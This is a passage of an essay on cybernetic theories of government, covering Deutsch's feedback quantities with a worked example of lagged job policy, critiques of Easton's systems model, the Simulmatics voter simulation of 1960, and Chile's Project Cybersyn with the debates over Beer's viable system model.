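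This answers part of an older objection to thinking of the state as a machine. The German jurist Carl Schmitt had argued that no apparatus of laws and offices can keep order in a crisis that exceeds its capacity to respond, so somebody has to decide what to do. Bates (2020), in *The political theology of entropy*, argues that the problem of such open decisions was also central to influential cybernetic approaches to politics, although scholars usually assume it is missing from them. Deutsch made room for new decisions but said much less about who is entitled to make them.

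For the narrower problem of reaching a goal that is already settled, Deutsch borrowed four quantities from control engineering.

| Quantity | Meaning | A ministry that wants full employment | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the situation changes | Factories close more quickly than before | Harder |
| Lag | The delay between information and the action that responds to it | The ministry acts on last quarter's figures | Harder |
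| Gain | How large a change each correction makes | The number of jobs it creates for each one missing | Easier up to a point, then harder |
| Lead | How far ahead the organisation predicts correctly | A good forecast of the next closures | Easier |

Deutsch applied the idea of load to international politics. Merritt, Russett and Dahl (2001), in *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, explain his view that when states unite, their people deal with each other more, which gives the common government more to handle. If its capacities do not keep up, the union can produce frustration and hostility, so a premature attempt at world government might make war more likely. In the mid-1960s, Deutsch and his colleagues interviewed French and West German leaders and studied public opinion and the press. They found that people expected more from a united Europe than its institutions had the support to deliver, and Deutsch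 advised against further immediate steps towards unification. The idea of load gives a good reason for caution, but it does not specify how much load is too much.

### Why a late correction can make things worse

Lag is the most useful of the four quantities because its effects are hard to guess. Krippendorff defines it as the time information takes to pass through one complete feedback loop. In his example, a target is harder to hit when the gunner takes longer to learn where it is or the shell takes longer to arrive.

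Suppose a region has 10,000 fewer jobs than its government wants. Each quarter the government creates or cuts public jobs, but it has to rely on figures for the quarter before. If x(t) is the shortage in quarter t, in thousands of jobs, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − g x(t−1),

where g is the gain. With a gain of 1, the government creates exactly as many jobs as the latest figures show to be missing. With a gain of 0.25, it creates a quarter as many. Suppose the shortage was 10 in each of the first two quarters.

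| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage when g = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortage when g = 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The government with the higher gain eliminates the shortage by the third quarter. But its latest figures still show 10,000 missing jobs, so it creates another 10,000, leaving the region with 10,000 more than it wants. It also learns of the surplus late, and so cuts too many jobs. The cycle repeats every six quarters and never settles, although nobody has miscalculated and nothing outside has disturbed the region. With up-to-date figures, the same policy would have removed the shortage in one quarter and then stopped.

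The more cautious government approaches its target slowly and does not overshoot. With a gain between 0.25 and 1, a government overshoots but the swings shrink, while above 1 they grow. With a gain of 1.5, a shortage of 10,000 jobs becomes a surplus of 20,000 by the fourth quarter and a shortage of about 36,000 by the seventh. The results are the same if the figures arrive without delay but the government takes an extra quarter to act on them.

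A government can use lead to make up for lag. If it remembers that it created 10,000 jobs last quarter, it can subtract them from the shortage shown in the old figures, conclude that the shortage is over, and do nothing. This works only if it knows what its measures achieved. If half of the new public jobs went to people who left private ones, the estimate will be wrong.

The model therefore explains how a competent and well-meaning government can cause the swings it is trying to prevent, and why acting more forcefully may be the wrong response. Economists were reaching similar conclusions. In 1954 A. W. Phillips, an engineer turned economist, showed that delayed corrections could make an economy fluctuate.

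The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the target. Suppose one party wants a job for everybody, while another wants some unemployment because it thinks this keeps inflation down. If they alternate in office, employment will rise and fall even if the statistics are instant and each party hits its target exactly. Somebody who saw only the employment figures might blame slow reporting and recommend a faster statistical office, which would not resolve the disagreement. Deutsch knew that governments change their goals, but load, lag, gain and lead measure progress towards a given goal and can't be used to choose between goals.

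### What the critics found missing

Critics often complained that Easton's model barely describes how officials make decisions. In his diagram, demands and support enter a box and decisions come out. Two governments could face the same demands with the same support and pass opposite laws because one has a strong upper house or a stubborn finance minister, and the diagram would not show why.

Easton's work on demands is a partial defence of the model, since much of politics consists of deciding which requests officials ever have to consider. Rasmussen adds that the model doesn't prevent anyone from studying what happens inside the political system. He thinks parliaments, parties and other institutions must be studied before the system as a whole can be. This is a fair reply to the charge that the model excludes institutions, but it implies that the explanation has to come from outside the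 model.

Rasmussen was more concerned with who counts as part of the political system. Easton's examples of authorities are office-holders such as chiefs, legislators, judges and administrators. But in many Western countries, unions and employers set wages that bind people as firmly as a law would, and people in medieval Europe considered the church's decisions binding as well as the king's. Rasmussen argues that these bodies meet Easton's own test, which is whether people think they have to obey, so they allocate values themselves and do not merely influence officials who do. He would judge whether a decision is political by its effect, regardless of who makes it. His version is truer to Easton's definition, but it makes the boundary of the political system harder to identify.

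Other critics thought that a theory about how systems survive must favour whoever is in charge. Bang writes in *A Rejoinder* that the political scientist Dag Anckar read the model as a theory of the survival of the elite, and that Bang had a similar suspicion at first. But Bang (1982) argues in *Nothing but Survival?* that these critics confuse persistence with self-maintenance. A regime maintains itself if it stays much as it is, whereas a political system persists, in Easton's sense, if the society can still make binding decisions by some means. A revolution may allow it to do so.

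Jan-Erik Lane, the critic whom Bang answers, used the French monarchy before 1789 as an example of a political system that lacked support and so did not persist. Bang replies that only a regime fell, because the French went on governing themselves as one society. The political system would have failed to persist if France had split in two, as Korea and Vietnam did, or if another state had absorbed it, as happened to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Easton suggested that France may have survived as a society only because it was ready to replace its regimes. He also insisted that persistence was a tool of analysis, not something to admire, and that people might reasonably prefer to let their political system collapse.

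Bang's defence refutes the charge that Easton sided with the people in power, though Bang grants that Easton sometimes confused the two ideas himself. But it makes persistence a very easy condition to meet. Germany met it in 1933, when a dictatorship replaced a democracy, and most people who ask whether a political system will survive want to know about changes of that kind. Lane, in *The systems model and political science*, a reply to an earlier article by Bang, still found it unclear what persistence is and what causes it.

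### Deutsch's answer to Wiener

These things are also hard to measure. A petition with a million signatures and a telephone call from a banker are both demands, but they have no common unit. Some political scientists lost patience, and Rasmussen reports that critics at a conference in Turin in September 1969 proposed giving up the new vocabulary and going back to the study of the state. He thought the theorists had disappointed their most optimistic supporters but had not failed altogether.

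Deutsch took the problem of measurement more seriously than most. Wiener had doubted that social scientists would ever have good enough data for his methods. According to Alker, Deutsch publicly answered this doubt in a 1975 memoir of Wiener. Alker likens the answer's hopefulness to that of later work on managing complex systems.

By then Deutsch had spent two decades trying to supply the data. He collected figures on migration, the spread of languages, trade and mail, according to Merritt and colleagues, two of whom helped him. He also set up the Yale Political Data Program, whose *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators* (1964) gave other researchers a large body of comparable figures on many countries. He looked for ways to measure his more abstract ideas too. To measure how preoccupied a country was with itself, for example, he compared the volume of its internal communications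 and transactions with the volume that crossed its borders.

These efforts answer the complaint that political scientists had no figures, but they are a weaker answer to Wiener's point that the meaning of such figures changes. For example, the number of letters sent between two countries is a good measure of contact while people write to each other, but a poor one after they start to telephone.

Among Deutsch's papers, Alker found an unfinished attempt by Deutsch and Wiener to model how closely two nations attend and respond to each other. Alker judges that the two men had nowhere near enough data to estimate its five pages of matrix equations. In *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, published more than twenty years after Deutsch's book, Powell (1985) still described a simulation of the United States Congress based on Deutsch's ideas as an initial effort.

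Some of his quantities are easier to measure than others. An auditor can measure lag by counting the days between a flood warning and an evacuation order. To measure gain, the auditor would have to know what the order changed, which requires estimating how many people would have left without it.

### Power and meaning

Many political conflicts come from differing interests rather than poor communication. A landlord and a tenant may understand each other perfectly and still want different rents. Modelling government as a steering system can obscure this, because it can make politics look like a technical problem that faster communication would solve for everyone.

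Deutsch had an answer to the charge that he had left power out. In *The Nerves of Government*, he described power in a narrow sense as the ability to talk instead of listening, and as "the ability to afford not to learn". Someone with this kind of power can receive feedback without changing their behavior. The owner of the only mill in a town, for example, can ignore complaints about wages because the workers have nowhere else to go, while a smaller employer who ignored them would lose staff and have to change.

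This definition implies that powerful organisations will often be badly informed, since nothing forces them to pay attention, and that they will be slow to adapt when their power starts to fail. It also gives a reason for Wiener's remark that the state is stupider than most of its components. Alker quotes a similar remark by Deutsch, that the Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, may be "more slow-witted than his components" even though it sees further.

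But the definition covers only power over one's own behaviour when unwelcome news arrives. Power can also prevent the news from arising. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up for public decision. If the mill owner's workers expect dismissal for complaining, the owner receives no complaints to ignore, and the workforce would look contented in a diagram of the town's messages. Easton's chapters on demands describe where such silences come from, but researchers cannot detect them by counting the demands that reach officials.

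Marxists had a different objection. They argued that the state in a capitalist society serves the dominant classes whatever messages it receives. Easton (1981), in *The Political System Besieged by the State*, replied by examining the most elaborate theory of this kind, by Nicos Poulantzas. He complained that Poulantzas explained at length what the state does without making clear what it is. Political scientists had introduced the idea of a political system in the 1950s partly to avoid the word "state", which by Easton's count had at least 140 definitions. His criticism of Poulantzas is strong, but showing that Poulantzas's theory is vague does not show that class matters less than the Marxists thought.

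Meaning is harder to put back into the model than power. Low turnout at an election may show that people are content or that they have given up, and the turnout figure alone is not enough to tell which. Bang, though sympathetic to Easton, treats meaning as a basic category of social science. To identify what somebody is doing, an observer has to know the shared rules and language that give the action its significance. Bang thinks that Easton's model allows for this. The British political system has lasted through many changes of regime and territory partly because enough people still thought of themselves as members of it. If that is right, judging the condition of a political system requires knowing what messages mean to the people who send them, as well as how many they send.

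### Simulmatics and its 480 kinds of voter

The Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, had a narrower aim than Deutsch. It tried to predict how voters would respond to an issue. Its president, Edward Greenfield, came from advertising. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, and Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, helped build its model of the electorate.

They began with punched cards from more than 60 old national opinion polls, which together covered over 100,000 interviews. The cards came from an archive at Williams College in Massachusetts. They sorted the respondents into 480 types by characteristics such as region, religion, race, sex, income and party. One type was lower-income white Catholic women in eastern cities who were Democrats. They also grouped the survey questions into 52 topics. For each type and topic, the computer stored how many people had answered and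 what percentages were in favour, against or undecided.

This left about 200 people in an average type, and fewer for most topics, since no survey covered every topic. To estimate opinion in a state, the researchers worked out how many voters of each type lived there and assumed people of the same type behaved alike throughout a region. In the model, Maine differed from Massachusetts only because it had a different mix of types.

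In its first report, in the spring of 1960, the company told the Democrats that Black voters in the North had been drifting towards the Republicans. In August, according to Pool and Abelson, John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign asked for three more reports. The most important question was what would happen if Kennedy's Catholicism became a bitter issue. The researchers counted some Catholic Republicans as Kennedy voters. They also subtracted some Protestants who would otherwise have voted Democratic, in proportion to the hostility to a Catholic president that their voter type had shown in earlier surveys. They concluded that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose to prejudice. If the issue became more heated, he might gain among Catholics and others who resented bigotry, so he had little reason to avoid it.

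Pool and Abelson published a test of the model in 1961. They had ranked 32 states, none of them in the South, by how well Kennedy would do if religion dominated the campaign. The correlation between the model's estimates and his actual share of the vote was 0.82, so the estimates accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in his share across those states, even though the model used no surveys from after 1958.

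But a correlation does not show whether the overall level is right. A model that put Kennedy ten points too high in every state would have scored just as well. Kennedy won the national popular vote by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and a correlation of this kind could not have shown who would win. The test also needed a simpler prediction for comparison. Rhode Island and Massachusetts ranked highest, which anyone who knew where Catholics lived could have predicted without the model.

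It is also unclear whether the reports changed anything. Kennedy addressed the religious issue in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston that September, as Simulmatics had recommended, but he also had other reasons to do so, and other advisers. When the press described the company's computer as a secret weapon, his press secretary, Pierre Salinger, denied that the campaign had used it.

People had objected to the project before it produced any results. In 1959 Newton Minow, a lawyer close to the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson, wrote to the historian Arthur Schlesinger that it could not work, was immoral and ought to be illegal. Schlesinger shared some of his unease but did not want to help suppress a new idea. Eugene Burdick, a political scientist who wrote thrillers, dramatized the worry in *The 480* (1964), a novel in which experts use a computer to promote a presidential candidate.

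Minow thought the model could not work, but his moral objection to it is serious only to the extent that it does. Even then the objection is not decisive, as the religious question shows. Kennedy could use the prediction to confront a prejudice openly, though another candidate could have used the same table to find out which prejudices were worth encouraging. The people interviewed had no say in how the interviews were used, since they had answered a pollster's questions years earlier and the results went to a campaign that might not share their aims. Researchers who now simulate publics with language models face the same problem.

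Simulmatics later took on research for the Defense Department in Vietnam, and it went bankrupt in 1970.

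## Project Cybersyn and the dispute over it, from 1971

While political scientists in the United States were modelling government as a control system, Chile's government set out to build one for its industries. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had won the presidency in 1970 and wanted to transform the economy without breaking the constitution. The historian Eden Medina interviewed many of the people involved for *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006). By the end of 1971, she writes, the state had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other private firms. Workers had seized some factories on their own initiative, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state expropriated in Allende's first year had been on its original list.

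The government sent in its own managers, called interventors. The parties in Allende's coalition divided these posts evenly, whether or not each had enough capable people, and some workers refused to listen to an interventor from a rival party. Corfo, the state development agency responsible for the firms, found them harder and harder to monitor. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post at Corfo, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer was a British consultant and a friend of Wiener's who had applied cybernetics to the steel industry. He arrived in Santiago that November, charged 500 dollars a day, and made eleven visits over the next two years. The project became known as Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy".

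### The viable system model

Beer wanted to know what allows an organisation to survive in changing surroundings. He started from variety, the number of distinct states a system can be in. The British cybernetician Ross Ashby had shown that a controller needs as much variety as the disturbances it has to counter. Suppose 12 things can go wrong in a factory, and the manager has three possible responses. If no response gives the same result for two different problems, the manager cannot reduce the number of possible results below four (12 divided by 3). To do better, the manager needs more responses or fewer problems.

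A minister responsible for hundreds of factories is in a much worse position than that manager. Beer concluded that people in the factories had to solve most problems themselves and pass on only the few they could not. This is close to Hayek's view that the "man on the spot" has to decide, although Hayek relied on prices to connect such people and Beer relied on an organisation.

Beer's viable system model divides the work of any lasting organisation into five levels, which he based on the human nervous system. Raúl Espejo, Cybersyn's director in Chile, gives the levels plainer names than Beer's numbers in *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (2015).

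| Level | What it does | In one state firm | In Corfo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Implementation | Does the work | The plants | Committees for sectors such as textiles and steel |
| 2. Coordination | Carries figures between units and upwards | An information unit | The telex network and data processing |
| 3. Cohesion | Runs daily operations as a whole | The operations manager | Corfo's general administration |
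| 4. Intelligence | Looks outward and ahead | A development office | The planning staff, with an operations room and an economic simulator |
| 5. Policy | Sets the overall direction | The board and the interventor | Corfo's executive vice-president |

The first three levels handle ordinary business. The top two step in when something threatens the whole organisation and the levels below have failed to deal with it. Most Chilean firms had nobody at the fourth level, and Beer thought the same was true of most companies elsewhere.

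Each unit at the first level is also a viable system with five levels of its own, so a plant has its own policy level, and so does each workshop in it. Herman Schwember, one of Beer's Chilean colleagues, drew twelve nested systems, from a single worker up to the nation.

Beer explained all this to Allende on 12 November 1971. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. He asked for a decentralised system, free of bureaucracy, that workers would help run. Beer had reserved the fifth level for the president, but according to Beer, when he reached it in his explanation, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." In the diagrams that Corfo later drew, the fifth level belonged to an interventor or to the head of Corfo. The model requires somebody to set policy, but this can equally well be a president, a board or an assembly.

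### Four parts and one computer

Chile had fewer than 50 computers from the three American suppliers in the late 1960s. The state computing company, ECOM, owned four large mainframes, but they were in such demand that it could offer the project time on only one. Beer therefore designed a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone and radio links, around a single computer. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her 2011 book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, that the state telecommunications company happened to have 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed.

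Cybersyn had four parts, and they made very different amounts of progress before the military coup of September 1973.

| Part | Intended use | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, the telex network | Bring in figures from every nationalised firm each day | In regular use |
| Cyberstride, a computer program | Spot changes in the figures early and warn the firm | Running, but slow |
| CHECO, an economic simulator | Let officials try out policies on a model of the economy | Experimental |
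| The operations room | Let officials see the situation and decide together | A prototype that never went into operation |

Cybernet's telex machines were popular for reasons that had little to do with cybernetics. The team sometimes won over factory managers by promising them a free telex, and some private factory owners asked to join to get one too.

The firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of Cyberstride in London while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, and Beer sent a jubilant telex to a colleague in England saying that they had done the impossible. When the team tested CHECO on national statistics, the results were disappointing, which Beer attributed to the figures dating from different times.

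The operations room became the best-known part of the project. Seven chairs stood in a circle, facing screens on the surrounding walls. The occupants used large buttons instead of a keyboard because Beer assumed the men in the chairs would not be able to type. He thought the buttons would also suit committees of workers and remove "the girl" who would otherwise sit between the men and the machinery. Medina points out that the project's idea of a worker evidently did not include the typist.

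### How a warning was to travel

Before a firm could join, engineers visited it, drew a flowchart of its production, picked about five critical measures and set an acceptable range for each. One measure was the share of employees absent on a given day, which Beer treated as an index of "social unease".

Suppose a state textile mill can weave 10,000 metres of cloth a day with its present machines and staff, and usually weaves about 8,000. Its output is about 80 per cent of capacity, a percentage officials can compare with that of a cement works. Every day somebody at the mill telexes its figures to Santiago, where staff enter them into the mainframe. The Cyberstride software filters out figures that look normal, so officials have fewer to read.

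One day the mill reports 65 per cent. The cause might be brief, such as a power cut, or lasting, such as a shortage of yarn. To tell which, Cyberstride used a forecasting method that the statisticians P. J. Harrison and C. F. Stevens had published in 1971. It assigns probabilities to several explanations of an odd figure, including an isolated anomaly, a sudden shift to a new level and the start of a trend, and revises them as new figures arrive.

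In a simplified version, the mill's figures normally vary by about 3 points either way, and a single bad day is, from past experience, four times as likely as a lasting drop. A reading of 65 fits both explanations equally well, so the odds stay at four to one. If the next day's reading is 79, the odds in favour of a single bad day rise to more than a thousand to one. If it is 66, the odds become thousands to one in favour of a lasting drop, because a mill that had returned to normal would almost never report a figure 14 points too low.

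The program could therefore raise an alarm on the second day, even though nobody had programmed it with information about looms or yarn, but it could not identify the cause. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022, last updated March 2026) that the message would have amounted to "there's something up at the mill". Beer called this an algedonic signal, meaning a signal of pain or pleasure sent without reasons.

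Under Beer's design, the warning went at first only to the mill's interventor, who had a fixed period to solve the problem however he liked. If the figures did not recover in time, the committee for the textile sector was told. After that, the problem could go to Corfo's general administration, then to a meeting in the operations room, and finally to the head of Corfo, who might order the mill to change what it was doing.

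Beer called the choice of these periods "designing freedom". If the mill had a month, the clothing factories that depended on it might run out of cloth. If it had a day, it would have no real independence. He believed careful analysis could find the period that gave each firm as much independence as possible without harming the economy as a whole. The engineers who modelled the mill set the period, so its independence depended on their choice.

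### What the factories experienced

The system was too slow for its main purpose. When jobs on the first mainframe, an IBM 360/50, began to take more than 48 hours, the project moved to a less busy Burroughs machine. Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, recalls that data and reports arrived a few days late, which the team called "almost real time". By then, a mill manager would already know that the yarn had run out. Shalizi thinks Cyberstride failed completely at catching problems early, and that this made busy managers even less willing to send in their figures. The team spent much effort reminding them.

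A delay of a few days mattered much less to ministers, because their economic statistics had previously taken about six months to compile. From late 1972 Corfo used the telex network to write a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, which was hand-delivered to the presidential palace. This was less than Beer had promised, but it left the government better informed.

By May 1973, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms, more than a hundred of them, were part of Cybersyn to some extent. These firms earned half of the sector's revenue, so the team had evidently connected many of the larger ones. The figures come from Allende's annual message to Congress and do not measure how often anyone acted on the data.

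In practice, the firms seem to have lost their protected time to solve their own problems. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent each day's results to the control room at Corfo without notifying the interventors. Her later book, which Shalizi quotes, describes staff alerting the firm, Corfo's telex room and Espejo at the same time. The accounts differ on whether the firm was told, but in both, its superiors knew before it had a chance to act. A shortage of computers didn't force the team to do this, since the staff could have held a message back for a week as easily as they sent it.

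Workers had little to do with Cybersyn. Beer wanted them to model their own factories, since they knew the plants best. The engineers had instructions to cooperate with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. The team prepared training courses, which the coup cut short, and most workers never learned that the system existed. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a manager who was truly motivated by the central idea. He feared that the result would be more bureaucracy.

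Medina found one more encouraging case at Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, where the interventor said that employees used the production figures to argue for bonuses. He was also a director of ECOM, and the factory stopped work on the system when he left.

The operations room was also less advanced than it looked. Its screens had no connection to a computer. Graphic designers drew every chart by hand, and projectors displayed the charts as slides. Shalizi notes that Medina's book never mentions a decision-maker consulting CHECO.

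### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 an association of truck owners with 40,000 members went on strike after the government proposed a state transport body that would compete with them. Shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined, aiming to bring the economy to a halt. The government needed to keep food and fuel moving in a country where nearly everything travelled by road.

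Flores opened an emergency centre at Corfo with 20 telex machines. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned from the messages which roads were open, where supplies had run low and where the remaining trucks were. Gustavo Silva, in charge of energy at Corfo, recalled that this information let the government coordinate some 200 loyal trucks against the 40,000 drivers on strike.

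A political settlement ended the strike, although some retellings suggest that the network broke it. Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet and, according to Shalizi, appeased the conservatives for a time in other ways. Shalizi thinks the network gave the government more time and a stronger bargaining position. That seems the fairest estimate, since nobody can know how long the government would have held out without the network.

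The strike is weak evidence for Beer's ideas in particular. The emergency centre used neither Cyberstride nor the operations room, and Shalizi remarks that telegrams would have worked as well. The centre did rely on feedback in the ordinary sense, because officials sent a truck, heard that the road was blocked and sent it another way. But the messages were quite unlike algedonic signals, because they were sentences from people who could explain what was wrong.

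Schwember wrote to Beer that the project's influence had grown beyond their wildest dreams, and Allende made Flores minister of economics. The project's two leaders drew opposite conclusions from the episode. Medina writes that Flores came to think no such system could cope with inflation, a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices and the threat of violence. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics from production to distribution and consumption, and had already proposed dials that citizens could use at home to show how content they were.

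Flores was right about the limits. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials once more used the network to find trucks and open roads. But opponents of the government attacked the vehicles that kept running, and about 20 people had died by the middle of the month. On 8 September Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces bombed the palace and overthrew him, and he died there. The new regime's officers tried and failed to understand the system, then dismantled the room.

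### Objections that better equipment could answer

Critics began attacking Cybersyn well before the coup. In January 1973 the Chilean weekly *Ercilla* ran an article about "Mr Beer's Big Brother", and the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* criticised the system as too centralised.

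*Qué Pasa*'s headline misdescribed the system that existed. The computer received a few production figures from each connected factory, several days late, and held no data on individual citizens. Medina found that observers in Chile and abroad, and even members of the team, tended to see Cybersyn as a collection of devices and overlook the political ideas behind it. According to Beer, some opposition party members wrote to congratulate him on the design, leaving aside the part about workers.

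The complaint about centralisation was better founded, because every figure went to a single machine in Santiago. This was largely due to the computing available at the time. Shalizi points out that the software would now run on anybody's phone, so each factory manager could have a private detector without reporting anything to the ministry. Cheaper computers would also have removed the delays and the hand-drawn slides.

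The American computer expert Herb Grosch, who knew Chile's equipment from advising its previous government on computing, attacked both the project's feasibility and its purpose. In a letter to *New Scientist*, he refused to believe that Beer's team could produce a new model on such a scale within months. He called the whole concept beastly and was glad that it was still only a bad dream. He was largely right about the timetable. The team had set itself a deadline of October 1972, but by then the operations room was unfinished and the simulator unproven. The unrealistic timetable does not support his objection to the concept itself, for which other critics gave reasons.

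Project Cybersyn was too constrained to be a fair test of management by feedback. It had only two years and one computer. During that time, the United States was cutting off Chile's credit and funding Allende's opponents, and prices were rising fast.

The system might not have worked in calmer times. Production was only one part of Chile's economic trouble, and Cyberstride did not measure hoarding, the black market or quarrels between parties. Beer later admitted that his model could not properly represent the changes in economic management under Allende that had nothing to do with legal ownership. Wiener had warned that statistics are least reliable when conditions change quickly, and Allende's government was deliberately trying to change the whole economy.

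### Who chooses the goal

Several critics argued that Beer's idea would be dangerous even with perfect equipment. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, sets out their arguments in order to answer them.

In a 1973 lecture, Beer argued that anyone who knows a system's objectives can calculate how much liberty its parts should have by working out what makes the whole effective. This is reasonable for the textile mill if Corfo wants as much clothing as possible, because an analyst can estimate how long the mill can be left alone before the clothing factories run short. But if the weavers would rather have shorter hours and less cloth, somebody must decide how much their wish counts before the calculation can begin.

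John Adams, who reviewed the lecture for *Science for People*, argued that Beer's formula worked only if people agreed about objectives, and the crisis in Chile was about who should control the country. He called the scheme "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" because it would work for a slave and his master just as it did for a worker and a minister.

Beer accepted part of this. He regarded cybernetics as neutral and acknowledged that the same tools could enrich capitalists or strengthen a fascist government. During 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar, and he complained to Espejo of the false position this put him in. But being useful to a tyrant does not make something a model of tyranny, since railways and telephones would be useful to a tyrant too. Adams's better point is that Beer wrote as if the objectives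 of a divided country were known.

In 1977 Patrick Rivett asked who controls the controller. In Beer's defence, no diagram of an organisation settles this by itself, and a country can put an elected parliament at the fifth level of his model. But elections and courts would then be restraining the controller, and his model does not explain how they do so.

Peter Checkland, reviewing one of Beer's later books in 1980, objected that the units Beer calls autonomous get only as much freedom as is "compatible with systemic cohesion". He thought this prospect "ought to scare us". But most federations and large companies have a similar rule. A city can set its own bus fares but can't print its own money. The important question is who decides that the whole is in danger. In many federations a court can rule against the central government, whereas in Beer's scheme the higher level decides for itself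 whether its intervention is justified. Beer believed that only the top could resolve a conflict between two divisions. An independent right of appeal might repair this fault in the idea.

Werner Ulrich made the most careful of these arguments in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981). He borrowed Immanuel Kant's distinction between theoretical reason, which explains what is, and practical reason, which guides decisions about what ought to be. Ulrich placed the viable system model entirely on the theoretical side. The model shows how an organisation can keep itself stable without an outside controller, but the organisation's purposes still have to come from outside. He concluded that Cybersyn's built-in purpose was efficient production, and that it helped workers only to become better tools. He thought it was closer to "managerial fascism" than to the democratic socialism the government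 wanted.

Thomas replies that the critics' notion of freedom is too simple. He borrows three tests from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: whether anything stops a person from doing what they choose, how wide their range of choices is, and who or what set the limits of that range. The tests can give different results. For example, a prisoner who may order anything from a short menu passes the first test but fails the other two.

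Thomas thinks that Ulrich neglects the second test. The coalition's programme estimated that half a million Chilean families had no home and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. More food and housing would have given these people choices they had never had, so production is not a trivial goal. This is a good answer to Ulrich's sneer about efficiency, but it does not answer his main claim, because Chileans also disagreed about how to produce more, who should own the factories and what to give up.

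On the third test, Thomas comes close to conceding Rivett and Ulrich's point, apparently without noticing. He holds that the model is value-free and cannot be blamed for how people use it, so anyone judging its use in Chile must look outside Beer's writings. He then applies the philosopher Karl Popper's criterion that a state is politically free if a majority can change the government without bloodshed. Allende had lost three presidential elections before he won one, and he respected the rules throughout. This is a good defence of Allende, but it locates Chile's freedom in its elections, which is roughly what Rivett and Ulrich were saying.

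Beer has a better reply to Ulrich, which is that the model repeats at each level. If every plant has its own policy level, a workers' committee can occupy it and choose some of the plant's purposes. Beer wanted each nationalised factory to have a simple operations room, with blackboards instead of screens, where such a committee could meet. The coup ended the project before anyone could find out whether this would work, so workers' absence from Cybersyn was partly bad luck. Even in the full design, though, a committee would have received production figures and a warning when production fell. It could have decided to ask the government for a different goal, but would have had to go through a union or a party, as the employees of Mademsa did when they took the figures and bargained over bonuses.

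### Tools without the model

In an April 1973 paper, Beer warned earlier than most of his critics that an old system of government might take over the new tools without changing itself. If people dismantled his invention in this way, he wrote, its parts could become instruments of oppression.

By then it was already happening, at least in a mild form. The government used the telex network because it was useful in a crisis, and the staff sent warnings directly to the highest level. Beer regarded this as a failure to adopt his design, but it can also count against the design. A safeguard is weak if it survives only when the authorities accept the entire scheme, since governments usually take the parts they find convenient. No law protected the interventor's time to solve a problem, and nobody could complain to an independent body when that time was lost.

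Something similar happened in Uruguay in the 1980s, when a team adapted Cybersyn's forecasting software for the president's office. Espejo admires their work but complains that they reduced the model to an information system and did not try to change the balance of power between the government and state firms. His own clients in Europe, by contrast, already had computer departments and mostly wanted help understanding how their organisations fitted together.

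For this reason Espejo considers the model, not the technology, to be Cybersyn's great contribution. He accepts some of the criticism of the operations room, which displayed a great deal of information but offered few ways to send out decisions. He still describes Cybersyn as a vision of a fairer society, and says it remains a utopia because of a lack of cultural, ethical and political progress. That explanation is a little too easy, because if a scheme for democratic management needs people to become more democratic first, it doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem, which is how to bring that change about.

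The model has long been used as a diagnostic tool. *New Zealand Pae Ora Healthcare Reforms 2022*, for example, applies it to a national health system. It helps analysts ask sensible questions, such as whether anyone in a ministry is responsible for looking ahead. Beer made the stronger claim that the model captured laws which every surviving organisation obeys. Thomas, though sympathetic, finds it hard to imagine an observation of a social organisation that would refute it. An analyst can nearly always find something in a firm that resembles each of the model's five levels and, if the firm collapses, can attribute the collapse to a defect in one of them.

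Crooked Timber's *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* describes a revival of interest in Cybersyn, helped by the fiftieth anniversary of the coup. Vehlken (2022) lists headlines that call it "The Socialist Internet", although the system had only one computer. Shalizi also once assumed there were several, and corrected the mistake after reading Medina's book.

Shalizi concludes that if Allende had survived and the team had finished its work, Chile would have had a pioneering version of what managers now call a dashboard, a display of indicators with alerts when one changes. It could not have replaced the market, because it could not work out where else the mill might get its yarn. Managers and officials still had to do that themselves after a warning. Calling it decentralised planning is, in Shalizi's word, "nonsense". A dashboard can be useful if it tracks the right things and the people watching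 it can act. Its politics depend on who sees the figures, who may decide how to respond, and whom those people answer to.

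## Citizens' reactions collected by telephone and dial, 1971 to 1973

Cybersyn gave ministers figures about factories but very little about what Chileans thought of their government. In 1972 Stafford Beer proposed a second scheme to fill this gap, Project Cyberfolk, in which people at home would turn a dial to show how pleased or displeased they were. In West Germany, the systems researcher Helmut Krauch had already broadcast something similar, using telephones and punched cards. Both men wanted decision-makers to learn the public's reactions within minutes instead of waiting for an election.

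### A debate interrupted by telephone

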